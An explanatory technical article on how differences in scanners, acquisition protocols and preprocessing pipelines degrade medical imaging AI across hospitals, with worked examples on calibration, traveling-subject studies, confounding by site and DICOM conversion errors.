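# Scanner, Protocol and Preprocessing Differences as Causes of Imaging AI Failure Across Hospitals

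## Why the same patient yields different images at different hospitals

Medical imaging AI is software that takes a scan, such as a radiograph, a CT or MRI volume or a digitized tissue slide, and gives clinicians a result, such as a probability of disease or a contour around a tumor. Most systems are neural networks, which developers train by adjusting millions of internal numbers until the outputs match known answers on a set of images. Those images come from a limited number of hospitals and machines. A hospital that later installs the software may use different machines and settings and process its images differently. The software can then make more errors there, even if the patients closely resemble those in the training set.

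An imaging device measures a physical quantity, such as the absorption of X-rays or the reflection of light, and computes an image from the measurements. Manufacturers and hospitals make choices in this process, and each choice affects the image to some degree.

### From the patient to the model

Suppose a woman with a small lung nodule has a chest CT at one hospital and another at a second hospital a day later. The nodule is the same, but differences arise before any X-ray reaches a detector. If she takes a shallower breath for one scan, her lungs will be denser. Each hospital also has its own protocol, the stored instructions for an examination, which sets the current and voltage of the X-ray tube. A lower current produces fewer X-rays and a grainier image, while changing the voltage changes how bright bone and injected contrast agent appear next to soft tissue.

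The detector turns the X-rays that pass through the patient's chest into electrical signals. Detectors differ in element size, which limits the finest visible detail, and in the electronic noise they add. In CT, reconstruction software then combines the signals from many angles into cross-sectional slices. The same raw measurements can yield a smooth or a sharp image, in thick or thin slices, depending on the settings. If the slices are 5 mm thick and a nodule is 4 mm across, every volume element (voxel) that contains nodule also contains some lung, so the nodule looks fainter than it would in thinner slices. MRI also needs reconstruction, but a plain radiograph does not.

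The manufacturer's software then applies post-processing to the image before it leaves the scanner. It may suppress noise, sharpen edges or adjust contrast, usually with proprietary methods tuned for human readers. A software upgrade, in mammography for instance, can change this step on an otherwise unchanged machine.

The scanner then saves the image in the DICOM format, whose header has standard fields for details such as the device, software version and settings. Some header fields determine how to interpret the pixel values. A CT file stores whole numbers, and the header supplies the slope and intercept that convert them to physical units. Some radiograph files store bone as dark, with a header field indicating that the viewing software should invert the image. An archive may also compress the images and lose fine detail.

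Before giving an image to the model, the AI pipeline preprocesses it, typically by resampling it to a fixed voxel size, cropping it and rescaling its brightness. The same code can affect images from two hospitals differently. For example, if it divides each pixel by the brightest value in the image, a metal implant in the field of view darkens everything else. The pipeline can also fail to process an image at all. Rothwell, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems*, ran four algorithms on British screening mammograms from Philips and GE machines. On the first attempt, one algorithm failed on 1,121 of 113,663 examinations and another on two, and the fixes included changing or deleting header fields. Wrongly scaled images are harder to notice than these failures because the model still produces a normal-looking score.

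### What counts as acquisition shift

Acquisition shift is a change in model inputs caused by how images are made rather than by who is imaged. A scanner effect is the part of a measurement or model output that changes with the device or its settings when the patient stays the same.

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) formalizes the idea. It uses Z for the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly, X for the image, which measures Z imperfectly, and Y for the label that the model should predict. Two hospitals can differ in one or more of the following ways.

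| Shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | The image that a given anatomy produces: P(X given Z) | Another scanner or protocol |
| Population | The anatomy of the people scanned: P(Z) | Older patients |
| Prevalence | The frequency of the disease: P(Y) | A specialist clinic instead of a screening program |
| Manifestation | How the disease appears in the body: P(Z given Y) | More advanced tumors at diagnosis |
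| Annotation | The label that a given image receives: P(Y given X) | Another grading scale, less experienced annotators |

In one example, developers train a brain tumor model on scans of mostly older patients from a 3 tesla research scanner, and a hospital then uses it on a 1.5 tesla clinical scanner. The difference in field strength causes acquisition shift, and the difference in patient age causes population shift. Because both shifts occur together, the hospital cannot tell from a drop in accuracy which one caused it.

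The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If only the disease frequency has changed and the new frequency is known, developers can correct for it by reweighting. A model should work on a new population without correction if its training data covered the anatomy found there and the model is flexible enough. If the labeling rules have changed, adjusting the images would not fix the mismatch, and experts may have to label images again. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of sepsis, whose official criteria changed from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction, so the term now covers a different group of patients.

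The literature does not use these names consistently. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists different scanners as a common cause of "covariate shift", a term that also covers changes in patient populations over time. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) places scanners under "conditional shift", together with differences in how disease manifests. Because both terms cover both scanner and patient differences, a reader has to check which of the two a paper varied.

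A study meant to vary only the scanner can easily vary the patients too. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) simulates acquisition shift by changing the proportion of test images from each of two devices in PadChest, a chest radiograph collection in which 40% of the images come from one device and 60% from the other. This is practical, but each device imaged different people. A cleaner design keeps the anatomy fixed. *A systematic approach to study the effects of acquisition parameters* is a protocol for a planned study that will image the same human breast tissue outside the body under several settings, then run published cancer detection models on every version.

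### Why a network reacts to differences that a radiologist overlooks

A radiologist reads a scan largely by its shapes. She adjusts the gray scale, ignores the noise and recognizes a nodule whether the image is slightly blurred or slightly sharp. A neural network receives only a grid of pixel values. Its first layers multiply each pixel and its neighbors by learned weights and add the products, so a small change in sharpness alters these sums across the whole image.

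An image has so many pixels that software can measure very faint changes in it. For example, if an image has 512 by 512 pixels (N = 262,144) and the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, software can estimate the noise amplitude with a relative standard error of about 1/√(2N), or 0.14%. A setting that reduces the noise by 2% therefore shifts the estimate by about 14 standard errors, although hardly any reader would see the difference. In real scans, neighboring pixels share some of their noise, which weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

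Training does little to make the network ignore such signals. If all training images are similarly sharp, training never tests how the network responds to sharper or blurrier ones. If sicker patients happened to be scanned on one machine, the traces that machine leaves in its images even help the network predict the diagnosis, a problem known as confounding by site.

Brain scans of traveling subjects, people whom researchers scan on several machines to compare the machines, provide direct evidence that images carry traces of the site where they were acquired. In *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability*, Avci, Borges and colleagues (2026) report that a classifier identified the site of such scans with an accuracy of 0.79. Because the same people were scanned at the different sites, the classifier could not have relied on differences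 in anatomy.

### Ranking, probabilities and thresholds

Whether a scanner effect does harm depends on how the hospital uses the model's output, and some of the usual performance measures are more sensitive to the effect than others. Discrimination, usually measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), is how well a model ranks diseased cases above healthy ones. The ROC curve plots the share of diseased cases flagged against the share of healthy cases flagged at every possible cut-off. *CheXstray* (2022) explains that an AUC of 0.90 means a randomly drawn diseased case scores higher than a randomly drawn healthy one 90% of the time, and 0.5 is chance. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Among patients given a 20% risk by a well-calibrated model, about 20 in 100 have the disease. Sensitivity (the share of diseased cases flagged) and specificity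 (the share of healthy cases not flagged) both depend on the operating threshold, which is the score above which the model flags a case.

A new scanner can raise a model's false positive rate without changing its AUC. In an illustrative example, healthy cases' scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of them. A new scanner then raises every score, healthy and diseased, by 0.5. The same threshold now flags 12.6% of healthy cases, because a case needs only 1.145 on the old scale to cross it. The AUC on that scanner is unchanged because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their ranking.

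Suppose also that diseased cases score with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 on the old scanner. The AUC is then 0.92 on either machine. The upward shift of 0.5 raises sensitivity from 64% to 80%, but among 10,000 people of whom 100 have the disease, it also raises false alarms from 495 to about 1,250. With a shift of 0.5 in the other direction, the model would miss more than half of the diseased cases. The upward shift also worsens calibration. If the model's probabilities were correct on the old scanner, the shift multiplies every patient's predicted odds by about 2.7, so someone with a true risk of 20% receives a prediction of 40%. Pooling equal numbers of cases from both scanners hardly reveals the problem, because the AUC only falls from 0.921 to 0.915.

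*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) tested a cancer detection model on mammograms from three makes of machine that the model had not encountered, using a threshold set on scans from a Hologic machine. The AUC held up, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted on all three. On an IMS Giotto machine, Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was only 0.295. It rose to 0.651 after the researchers mapped the Giotto scores onto the distribution of the Hologic scores, without using any diagnoses. This mapping preserves the order of the scores, so the model must already have been ranking the cases reasonably well. However, the Giotto scans came from Hungary and the Hologic scans from Britain, so some of the shift may come from differences between the women rather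 than the machines.

A different machine can also make an algorithm rank patients less accurately. Rothwell and colleagues tested four algorithms on Philips and GE mammograms. Three had statistically comparable AUCs on both, but the fourth had an AUC of 0.62 on Philips and 0.69 on GE. Here too, the two machines were at different screening sites and imaged different women.

Models that draw contours need another measure. The Dice score compares the region A that an expert outlined with the region B that the model outlined. It is twice their overlap divided by the sum of their sizes, 2|A∩B| / (|A| + |B|), and runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The score doesn't show whether the model outlined too much or too little. Suppose the expert outlines 100 voxels. A model that outlines only 80 of them scores 0.89, and so does a model that outlines all 100 plus 25 outside the expert's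 region. If one scanner leads to the first error and another to the second, the Dice score is the same on both, but the measured volume rises from 80 to 125 voxels, an increase of more than half.

### A retinal referral system on a second device

Optical coherence tomography (OCT) builds a three-dimensional image of the retina from reflected near-infrared light. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system, developed by the AI company DeepMind with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, that uses an OCT scan to recommend urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation only. A segmentation network first assigns every voxel to one of 15 classes, including retinal tissue, several kinds of fluid and image artifacts. A classification network then makes the recommendation from this tissue map alone.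 The designers separated the two stages so that the first would handle differences between scanners and the second would only have to assess disease.

All the original training scans came from Topcon machines. Ophthalmologists outlined tissues by hand in 877 scans, on about three of the 128 slices in each. The classification network was trained on the tissue maps of 14,884 scans with known referral decisions. On 997 new patients, also scanned on Topcon machines, the system gave 55 wrong recommendations (5.5%). The two best of eight human experts had error rates of 6.7% and 6.8% on the same scans.

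The team then ran the system on scans of 116 patients from another manufacturer's device, the Heidelberg Spectralis, and the error rate was 46.6%. To a human viewer, the new images were in some ways better, with higher contrast and a more clearly visible choroid, the tissue beneath the retina. The segmentation network labeled the clearer structures as additional retinal layers, so the classification network received inaccurate maps. The slices were also farther apart, at 120 micrometers instead of 47. The system contains five separately trained copies of the segmentation network, and the strong differences between their maps of these scans were a warning sign.

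To fix this, ophthalmologists outlined tissues on 527 slices from 152 Spectralis scans. The developers retrained the segmentation network on these slices and the 877 Topcon scans, after removing Topcon slices to match the Spectralis spacing. They also gave each device its own short set of input layers, but did not change the classification network. The retrained system made 4 errors on the same 116 patients (3.4%).

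That before-and-after comparison is unusually clean because both runs used the same patients, correct referrals and classification network. Neither case mix nor disease frequency can therefore explain the change. The new error rate is less certain, since 4 errors in 116 are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 9%. The repair also required somewhat more labeling than the training data alone. Training included no Spectralis scans with referral decisions, but the developers used another 112 labeled Spectralis scans to choose the network's design. The two stages did not improve accuracy on the original device, where a single network trained directly on the scans also had an error rate of 5.5%. Their advantage was that one part could be retrained without changing the rest.

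The increase in errors also depended on the device. On 61 scans from a third machine, a Zeiss Cirrus, the original system had an error rate of 16.4%, and retraining with only six hand-segmented scans lowered it to 9.8%.

The Moorfields results date from 2018 and come from the networks of that time and a single hospital group. Researchers still try to separate anatomy from the appearance a device gives its images, but doing so may not help as much as it did at Moorfields. Avci and colleagues trained a classifier for Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI from Siemens scanners and tested it on scans from GE machines. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.60, where guessing gives 0.50. Replacing the raw scans with maps designed to retain anatomy and discard acquisition-dependent contrast raised it to 0.65, but the difference was not statistically significant.

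## Measuring a scanner effect and separating it from a difference in patients

Most comparisons between scanners, including the mammography comparisons above, also compare different groups of patients. To separate the two effects, researchers have to keep the patients the same while changing the scanner. The table ranks the available designs from best to worst at doing this.

| Design | What stays the same | What can still mislead |
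|---|---|---|
| Same people or specimens on several devices | The anatomy | Few volunteers, usually healthy |
| Phantom on several devices | The object | The object is not tissue |
| Matched patients at different sites | The characteristics used for matching | All other characteristics |
| Several scanners in one hospital | The region, often the staff and software | Which patients go to which scanner |

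### The same people on several scanners

The anatomy of traveling subjects barely changes within a few weeks, so a consistent difference between their scans on two machines comes from the equipment or its settings. Each person needs more than one scan per machine, because even two scans on the same machine differ slightly. The comparison is easier in pathology, because pathologists can scan the same glass slide on several scanners.

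Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues (2019), in *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites*, used traveling subjects to separate the differences between Japanese sites into measurement bias, which comes from the scanner and its settings, and sampling bias, which comes from the people each site recruits. Resting-state functional MRI tracks blood oxygen in the brain while a person lies still. For every pair of 268 brain regions, the team calculated how closely the two regions' signals rose and fell together, which gave 35,778 connectivity values per person.

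Nine healthy men aged 24 to 32 visited 12 sites and completed 411 scanning sessions. A second dataset contained 805 people from nine sites, some healthy and others with depression, autism, schizophrenia or obsessive-compulsive disorder. More than 30% of the connectivity values in this second dataset differed significantly between sites, but each site had both its own scanner and its own participants. The researchers therefore fitted a linear model to the two datasets together:

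connectivity = average + measurement bias + sampling bias + disorder + individual + noise

The same nine travelers were scanned at every site, so their scans contain no sampling bias and can be used to estimate the measurement bias. Among the other participants, the differences between sites that remain after accounting for measurement bias and disorders are sampling bias.

The team compared the effects by their standard deviation across all connectivity values. The standard deviation was 0.066 for differences between individuals, 0.041 for measurement bias, 0.030 to 0.038 for the three disorders in the model and 0.021 to 0.027 for sampling bias. On average, scanners and their settings changed the measurements slightly more than the disorders did. The largest contributor to measurement bias was the phase-encoding direction, which affects how the image distorts, followed by manufacturer, receiver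 coil and scanner model.

Subtracting the estimated measurement bias reduced that bias by 29% in held-out data, compared with 3% for ComBat, a statistical correction that needs no traveling subjects. The comparison gives the traveling-subject method an advantage, because the same nine men supplied scans for both the estimate and the test. The traveling-subject method also improved both the depression and schizophrenia classifiers when they were tested on independent data. ComBat did better for depression but made the schizophrenia classifier worse than no correction.

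Travelers can calibrate only the scanners they visit, and sending many people to every site is slow and expensive. *Generalizable brain network markers of major depressive disorder across multiple imaging sites* applied the traveling-subject correction to the data used to search for a marker of depression, but used ComBat for the independent validation data.

In an illustrative example, mean cortical thickness differs by 0.30 mm between patients at two hospitals. When the same volunteers are scanned at both hospitals, their measurements differ by 0.20 mm in the same direction. The scanners therefore account for 0.20 mm, and the remaining 0.10 mm comes from a difference between the patients. If the standard errors are 0.03 mm for the difference measured in patients and 0.05 mm for the difference measured in volunteers, the standard error of the remainder is √(0.03² + 0.05²), or about 0.06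 mm. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.21 mm, so the patients may not differ at all. Scanning more volunteers would narrow this interval.

This subtraction also assumes that the scanner shifts patients' measurements by as much as it shifts volunteers'. A scanner that blurs fine detail might affect measurements of a thin, diseased cortex more than those of a healthy 27-year-old man's cortex. A team that wants to correct a model for use on patients should therefore include some people with the disease among the travelers.

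### The intraclass correlation

Studies with repeated scans often report the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between subjects:

ICC = subject variance / (subject variance + scanner variance + residual variance)

Suppose a measurement has a variance of 80 between subjects, 15 between scanners and 5 residual. If everyone has repeat scans on one scanner, the scanner adds the same offset each time and contributes no variance, so the ICC is 80/85, or 0.94. If the scans come from different scanners, the ICC is 80/100, or 0.80. A measurement can be highly repeatable on one scanner but less reliable across scanners, so a hospital that is adding a scanner needs the ICC across scanners.

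Some published ICCs measure consistency, which ignores any constant offset between scanners. In this example, the consistency ICC would be 0.94 even across scanners. A consistency ICC is adequate if the hospital only ranks patients within each scanner, but not if it applies one threshold to patients from all scanners.

The ICC also depends on how much the participants differ from one another. In a more uniform group with a subject variance of 20, the same scanners would give an across-scanner ICC of 20/40, or 0.50. It therefore helps to report the scanner's effect in the original units too. With the variances above, the difference between two scans of one person has a standard deviation of √(2 × 5), or 3.2, if both are done on the same scanner and √(2 × 20), or 6.3, if they are done on different scanners.

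In real data the gap can be much wider. Wachinger, Rieckmann and Pölsterl (2020), in *Detect and Correct Bias in Multi-Site Neuroimaging Datasets*, cite a 2010 analysis of the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, whose sites all use an optimized MRI protocol. In that analysis, the brain volumes measured for the same person varied roughly ten times as much across different machines as on one machine.

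### Phantoms

Volunteers cannot have dozens of CT scans for research, because each one exposes them to radiation. A phantom, a manufactured object with known properties, can go through any number of scanners. *Understanding Sources of Variation to Improve the Reproducibility of Radiomics* describes the Credence Cartridge Radiomics phantom, which medical physicists designed for radiomic features (numbers that a fixed formula computes from the pixels of a region). It has ten cartridges of about 10 by 10 by 3 cm, each with a different material or pattern.

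The physicists scanned the phantom on 17 CT scanners from the four major manufacturers, using each center's own chest protocol, and compared the results with scans of lung tumors in 20 patients. For some features, values varied about as much between scanners as between tumors. The variation between scanners depended on the feature and the material. It was largest for busyness, a measure of how rapidly neighboring pixels change, and smallest for texture strength.

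Because each center kept its own protocol, this result combines the effects of devices and settings. Phantoms can also help separate the two. When researchers scanned a radiomics phantom on 100 CT scanners at 35 clinics, using a single controlled protocol reduced overall variability by 57% compared with the clinics' own chest protocols. Much of the apparent difference between scanners therefore came from their settings.

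However, most phantoms have simple shapes and uniform density, while tumors have irregular edges and varied texture. The cartridges all have the same shape, so they cannot test features that describe a tumor's outline or its relation to the surrounding tissue. Noise-reduction software may also affect images of a rubber block and a lung differently. Since a phantom has no disease, scanning one cannot show how many cancers a model would miss.

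### Matched patients

A team without traveling subjects can select patients from two sites so that the groups match in age and sex. Glocker, Robinson and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data*, did this with brain MRI from 592 people, half from the Cambridge Centre for Ageing and Neuroscience study and half from UK Biobank, with 146 women in each half. Both studies used 3 tesla Siemens scanners of different models, with very similar protocols.

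The researchers removed the skull from each image, corrected uneven brightness, aligned the brains to a template and rescaled the intensities. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to recognize which study a scan came from. It was right for 96.96% of the scans, compared with 50% for guessing. When the alignment also stretched every brain to a standard size, accuracy rose to 98.82%, possibly because stretching involves interpolation between voxels. Even maps of gray matter, which should mainly reflect anatomy, revealed the study in 80% to 97% of cases.

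Matching covers only the characteristics the researchers chose. Volunteers for the two studies may have differed in health or education, so the classifier could have relied partly on anatomical differences. The Cambridge and UK Biobank scans therefore give weaker evidence of a scanner effect than Avci and colleagues' traveling subjects do.

Without matching, the effect of scanners is even harder to isolate. Wachinger and colleagues collected 35,320 brain scans from 17 datasets and trained a random forest, mainly on scans of healthy people, to identify which dataset each scan came from using 125 measurements of volume and cortical thickness. They used only some of the scans from the largest datasets so that those datasets would not dominate. The classifier was right 71.5% of the time, compared with about 8% by chance. Age and sex alone gave 37.9% accuracy, so the datasets clearly had different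 participants. The remaining accuracy may come from scanners, but also from other differences between participants.

### Several scanners in one hospital

A hospital with two machines can compare them using its own records. Its patients come from the same region, and often the same radiologists write the reports. If staff send each patient to whichever machine is free, the comparison comes close to a randomized experiment. More often, a machine belongs to a particular department, so the two machines may scan different kinds of patients.

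*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where the inpatient wards used portable X-ray machines from Konica Minolta and the emergency department used machines from Fujifilm. A network trained to recognize the department was right for all 6,254 test radiographs. The archive stored the Fujifilm images in inverted colors, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images themselves. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). A difference in a model's accuracy between these machines could therefore reflect the hardware, the color inversion or sicker patients.

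### Confounding by site

A link between machine and disease, like the one at Mount Sinai, also affects what a model learns. This confounding by site makes the model look accurate on test data from the same hospitals, where the link also exists, but it can fail where the link is absent.

Glocker and colleagues showed this by training random forests to predict a person's sex from a brain scan. They varied how many men and women came from each study, and whether the alignment preserved differences in brain size, which help predict sex.

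| Training and test data | Accuracy, brain size kept | Accuracy, brain size removed |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge only | 81.42% | 77.70% |
| UK Biobank only | 84.46% | 81.08% |
| Both, with sexes balanced | 82.60% | 79.73% |
| Women from Cambridge, men from UK Biobank | 94.59% | 98.99% |
| Trained on Cambridge, tested on UK Biobank | 81.42% | 73.65% |
| Trained on UK Biobank, tested on Cambridge | 78.04% | 62.16% |

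When all the women came from one study and all the men from the other, the classifier could identify sex from the study alone, and its accuracy rose to 98.99%. The fall to 62.16% has a different cause. That classifier was trained only on UK Biobank, where sex could not be inferred from the scanner, and some of the patterns it learned there worked less well on the Cambridge scans.

Zech and colleagues found confounding in a diagnostic task using 158,323 chest radiographs from Mount Sinai, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and an Indiana hospital network. The share labeled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Some of this gap arose because the Mount Sinai labels included cases where a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

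A network trained to detect pneumonia on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on a pooled test set from the two hospitals. Its AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai, 0.733 within the NIH and 0.815 in Indiana. The AUC is the share of pairs of one image with pneumonia and one without in which the network scores the pneumonia image higher. In roughly three quarters of the pooled pairs, the image with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the one without came from the NIH, so recognizing the hospital was enough to rank them correctly. Ranking patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861. A separate network trained to recognize the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sites.

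The team then built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, each with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had that rate, the AUC was 0.739 on pooled test data and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the pooled AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. The scanners were the same in both experiments, so the link between hospital and disease produced the inflated pooled result. The drop in Indiana is less certain, because the Indiana test data included only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals of the two results overlap.

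*Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) reports that models trained on the NLBSD dataset alone did best on its test images. Adding one outside dataset to the training data lowered performance, and adding two lowered it further. At a fixed threshold, sensitivity fell from about 0.66 to between 0.53 and 0.55, with similar specificity. The researchers attribute the decline to differences between the datasets and to negative transfer, in which training on one source makes a model worse on another. Comparing whole datasets cannot show how much of the decline comes from the mammography machines.

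### Recognizing the site does not prove that a model will fail

High accuracy from a site classifier does not prove that a diagnostic model is unsafe, because the two models can depend on different properties of the image. Suppose a simple diagnostic model computes its score as w·x, where x is a list of image features and w is a list of their weights. If a new scanner adds d to the features, the score changes by w·d. A site classifier can use any part of d, but the diagnostic score changes only if d affects features with nonzero weight. For example, a scanner that sharpens every image is easy to recognize, but it would not affect a model that uses only a nodule's average density, provided that sharpening leaves this density unchanged.

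The sex classifiers show this. When brain size was kept in the data, a random forest could identify which study 97% of the scans came from. Even so, the sex classifier trained on Cambridge data was right for 81.42% of the UK Biobank scans, only about three percentage points below one trained on UK Biobank data. Brain size helped predict sex on both scanners. In Zech's balanced experiment, the network also performed about as well on the Indiana data as on the pooled test data, although the two training hospitals were as easy to tell apart as before.

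Researchers can measure how far a scanner's effect overlaps with the signs of a disease. Yamashita and colleagues correlated each site's measurement bias with each disorder's connectivity pattern. The correlations averaged 0.13 in size and reached 0.31 for depression at one site. They concluded that the patterns were too similar to ignore and that their data needed correction.

*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) makes the same point about monitoring a model that links tissue images with text, which lost about 0.25 in AUC at one outside site. The researchers call input shift an "unsigned" measure because it registers any change in appearance, such as different staining, without indicating whether performance will suffer. They still regard it as a useful early warning.

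A weak site signal does not prove that a model is safe either. In the earlier illustrative example, a new scanner raised every score by half a standard deviation, which more than doubled the false positives. A classifier given only the scores of healthy patients, in equal numbers from both scanners, could identify the scanner correctly just 60% of the time.

### Attributing a drop in performance

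When a model does worse at a new hospital, the team can narrow down the cause in this order:

1. **Check that the drop is real and find out what changed.** With 39 pneumonia cases, the Indiana AUC of 0.815 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885. If the AUC is stable but sensitivity has fallen, the scores have probably shifted relative to the threshold.
2. **Look for software errors.** *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a model, not an imaging one, that predicts readmission to hospital. Its accuracy fell by 6.1% on average when it moved to a second hospital and by 15.4% in a subgroup with 41.8% of the patients. The researchers then corrected how the software extracted one input feature, and the change in inputs no longer caused a significant drop.
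3. **Compare the patients and the labels.** The team should compare age, disease severity and reason for referral, then measure performance again within similar groups. The same experts should also label a sample of cases from both hospitals.
4. **Change only the image.** The most direct test is to run the model on scans of the same people from both machines and compare the scores. If that is impossible, the team may be able to reconstruct stored raw data with the other hospital's settings.
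5. **Fix the suspected cause and test again on the same patients.** The Moorfields team did this when it retrained only the segmentation network. If performance does not recover, the team has missed a cause or the fix was inadequate.

Several causes may act together, and their combined effect may not equal the sum of their separate effects. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) divides the drop in performance among the causes using Shapley values, a method from game theory. Each cause's share is the effect of adding it to the causes already present, averaged over every order in which the causes could be added.

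In an illustrative example, a new scanner alone lowers the Dice score by 0.07, a new annotator alone lowers it by 0.03, and both together lower it by 0.12. If the scanner changes first, it accounts for a drop of 0.07. If it changes second, it accounts for 0.12 − 0.03, or 0.09. The scanner's share of the total drop is the average of these two values, 0.08, and the annotator's share is the remaining 0.04.

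Gordaliza and colleagues applied the method to models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions, using scans of 53 patients from four centers and outlines by seven annotators. When they tested a model on a new center, acquisition accounted for a 6.5% loss in Dice score and annotation for 2.6%. When they changed the annotator instead, annotation accounted for 7.4% and acquisition for 1.6%. Both experiments attributed more of the loss to the expected cause, but the standard deviations exceeded the averages. The analysis also divides the loss between only these two causes, so it may attribute the effects of differences between the centers' patients to acquisition.

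The team had no data in which only one cause had changed. They approximated such data by giving more weight to the original cases that most resembled the new ones, using weights from classifiers trained to tell old and new data apart. This works only if the old and new data overlap. If a classifier can identify the hospital an image came from almost perfectly, as it could with the chest radiographs, hardly any original images resemble the new ones and the estimated shares become unreliable.

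## Checking the software between scanner and model

A hospital should check for software errors before it studies the scanner, because it can use stored images instead of making new scans of volunteers or phantoms. If the pipeline mishandles files from a new machine, the model does worse on that machine, just as it would with a true scanner effect.

In *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, Gao, Hart and Sullivan (2026) trained a network to outline the fetal head in hospital ultrasound images, then ran it on images from a $1,350 handheld probe. Its average error in head circumference was 2.34 mm on hospital images. On handheld images of 18 patients, the error was 49.45 mm when the pipeline resized each image to the network's input shape, which is 1.5 times as wide as it is high. The handheld images are taller than they are wide, so resizing squashed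 every head more than twofold. Keeping the proportions and padding the empty space reduced the same network's error to about 17 mm, and adding a second pass on a close-up of the head brought it to 16.12 mm.

Better preprocessing removed 33 of the extra 47 mm of error, or about 70%, although the paper's abstract puts the share at a third. Part of the remaining error comes from the reference, which a sonographer measured on a different machine. For ten patients whose handheld images were also measured manually, the network differed from the manual measurement by only 8.12 mm. Tests on the training collection could not have exposed the resizing problem, because its images already have the right proportions, so both methods give identical results.

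### Choosing the series

A CT or MRI examination usually contains several series, such as thin and thick slices or scans with and without contrast agent, and the pipeline must pick the type the model requires. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that takes examinations from a hospital's image archive and runs models on them. At the Montreal Heart Institute, the software rejected 92 of 607 jobs because the examination contained no series of the required type. Some errors still reached clinicians, who cited a wrong series or the wrong side of the body in 19 of the 140 negative ratings they gave over 13 weeks.

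Files in the same series can also have inconsistent headers. *Image deidentification in the XNAT ecosystem* (2025) describes series in which every file was valid but key header fields differed from file to file. Software that checks files one at a time will accept such a series.

### Converting stored CT values

CT measures how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays in Hounsfield units (HU), with air at −1000 and water at 0. CT files commonly store only non-negative numbers, and Kitware's *DICOM Rescale Intercept / Rescale Slope and ITK* gives the formula that restores the original scale with the slope and intercept from the header:

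output value = slope × stored value + intercept

With a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1024, a stored value of 1024 means 0 HU, the value for water. Suppose the pipeline then prepares the scan as in *The Large Cancer Assistant (LCA)* (2026), which clips values to between −1000 and 400 HU and converts each value v to (v + 1000)/1400. The model receives values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The table shows its input for illustrative tissue values.

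| Material | True HU | Stored value | Correct input | Input if the intercept is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air | −1000 | 24 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Lung | −850 | 174 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Fat | −100 | 924 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Water | 0 | 1024 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Muscle | 50 | 1074 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Bone | 700 | 1724 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without the intercept, everything denser than −624 HU turns white. Fat, muscle and bone look the same, and a liver tumor disappears. A lung nodule remains visible as white on light gray, so a lung model may still find some nodules, which makes the mistake harder to notice.

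Changing software libraries can cause this error. The Python library pydicom's *Working with Pixel Data* describes the conversion as a separate function that the programmer has to call, whereas the reader in vtk-dicom applies it by default. A developer who switches from vtk-dicom to pydicom can therefore omit the conversion, and one who switches the other way can apply it twice, which puts water at −1024 HU and turns it black.

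Hard-coding an intercept of −1024 is not safe either. The documentation of ITK, another imaging library, shows a file with an intercept of −1000. Using −1024 for that file would make every value 24 HU too low, or 30% of the gray scale in an 80 HU brain window.

### Intensity windows and inverted images

A window is the range of values that the software spreads over the gray scale, with everything below it black and everything above it white. Models need different windows, so an input that suits one can be wrong for another. Neukirch (2026), in *Foundation Models vs. Radiomics for Lung Computed Tomography*, gave one network slices clipped to between −1000 and 400 HU and reduced to 256 gray levels, but gave two others the full range of Hounsfield units. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, takes three windows as the red, green and blue channels of a color image, according to the *MedGemma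 Technical Report* (2025).

*Application of artificial intelligence based on contrast-enhanced CT imaging* tested how changing the CT window affects a model that predicts whether gastric cancer has spread to the lining of the abdomen. Moving the window away from its usual center of 40 HU and width of 350 HU lowered the AUC to between 0.878 and 0.939, and each drop was statistically significant. If the network kept the weights it had learned with the usual window, these figures measure the effect of a deployment error. If the researchers retrained it for each window, the figures instead show which window is most informative.

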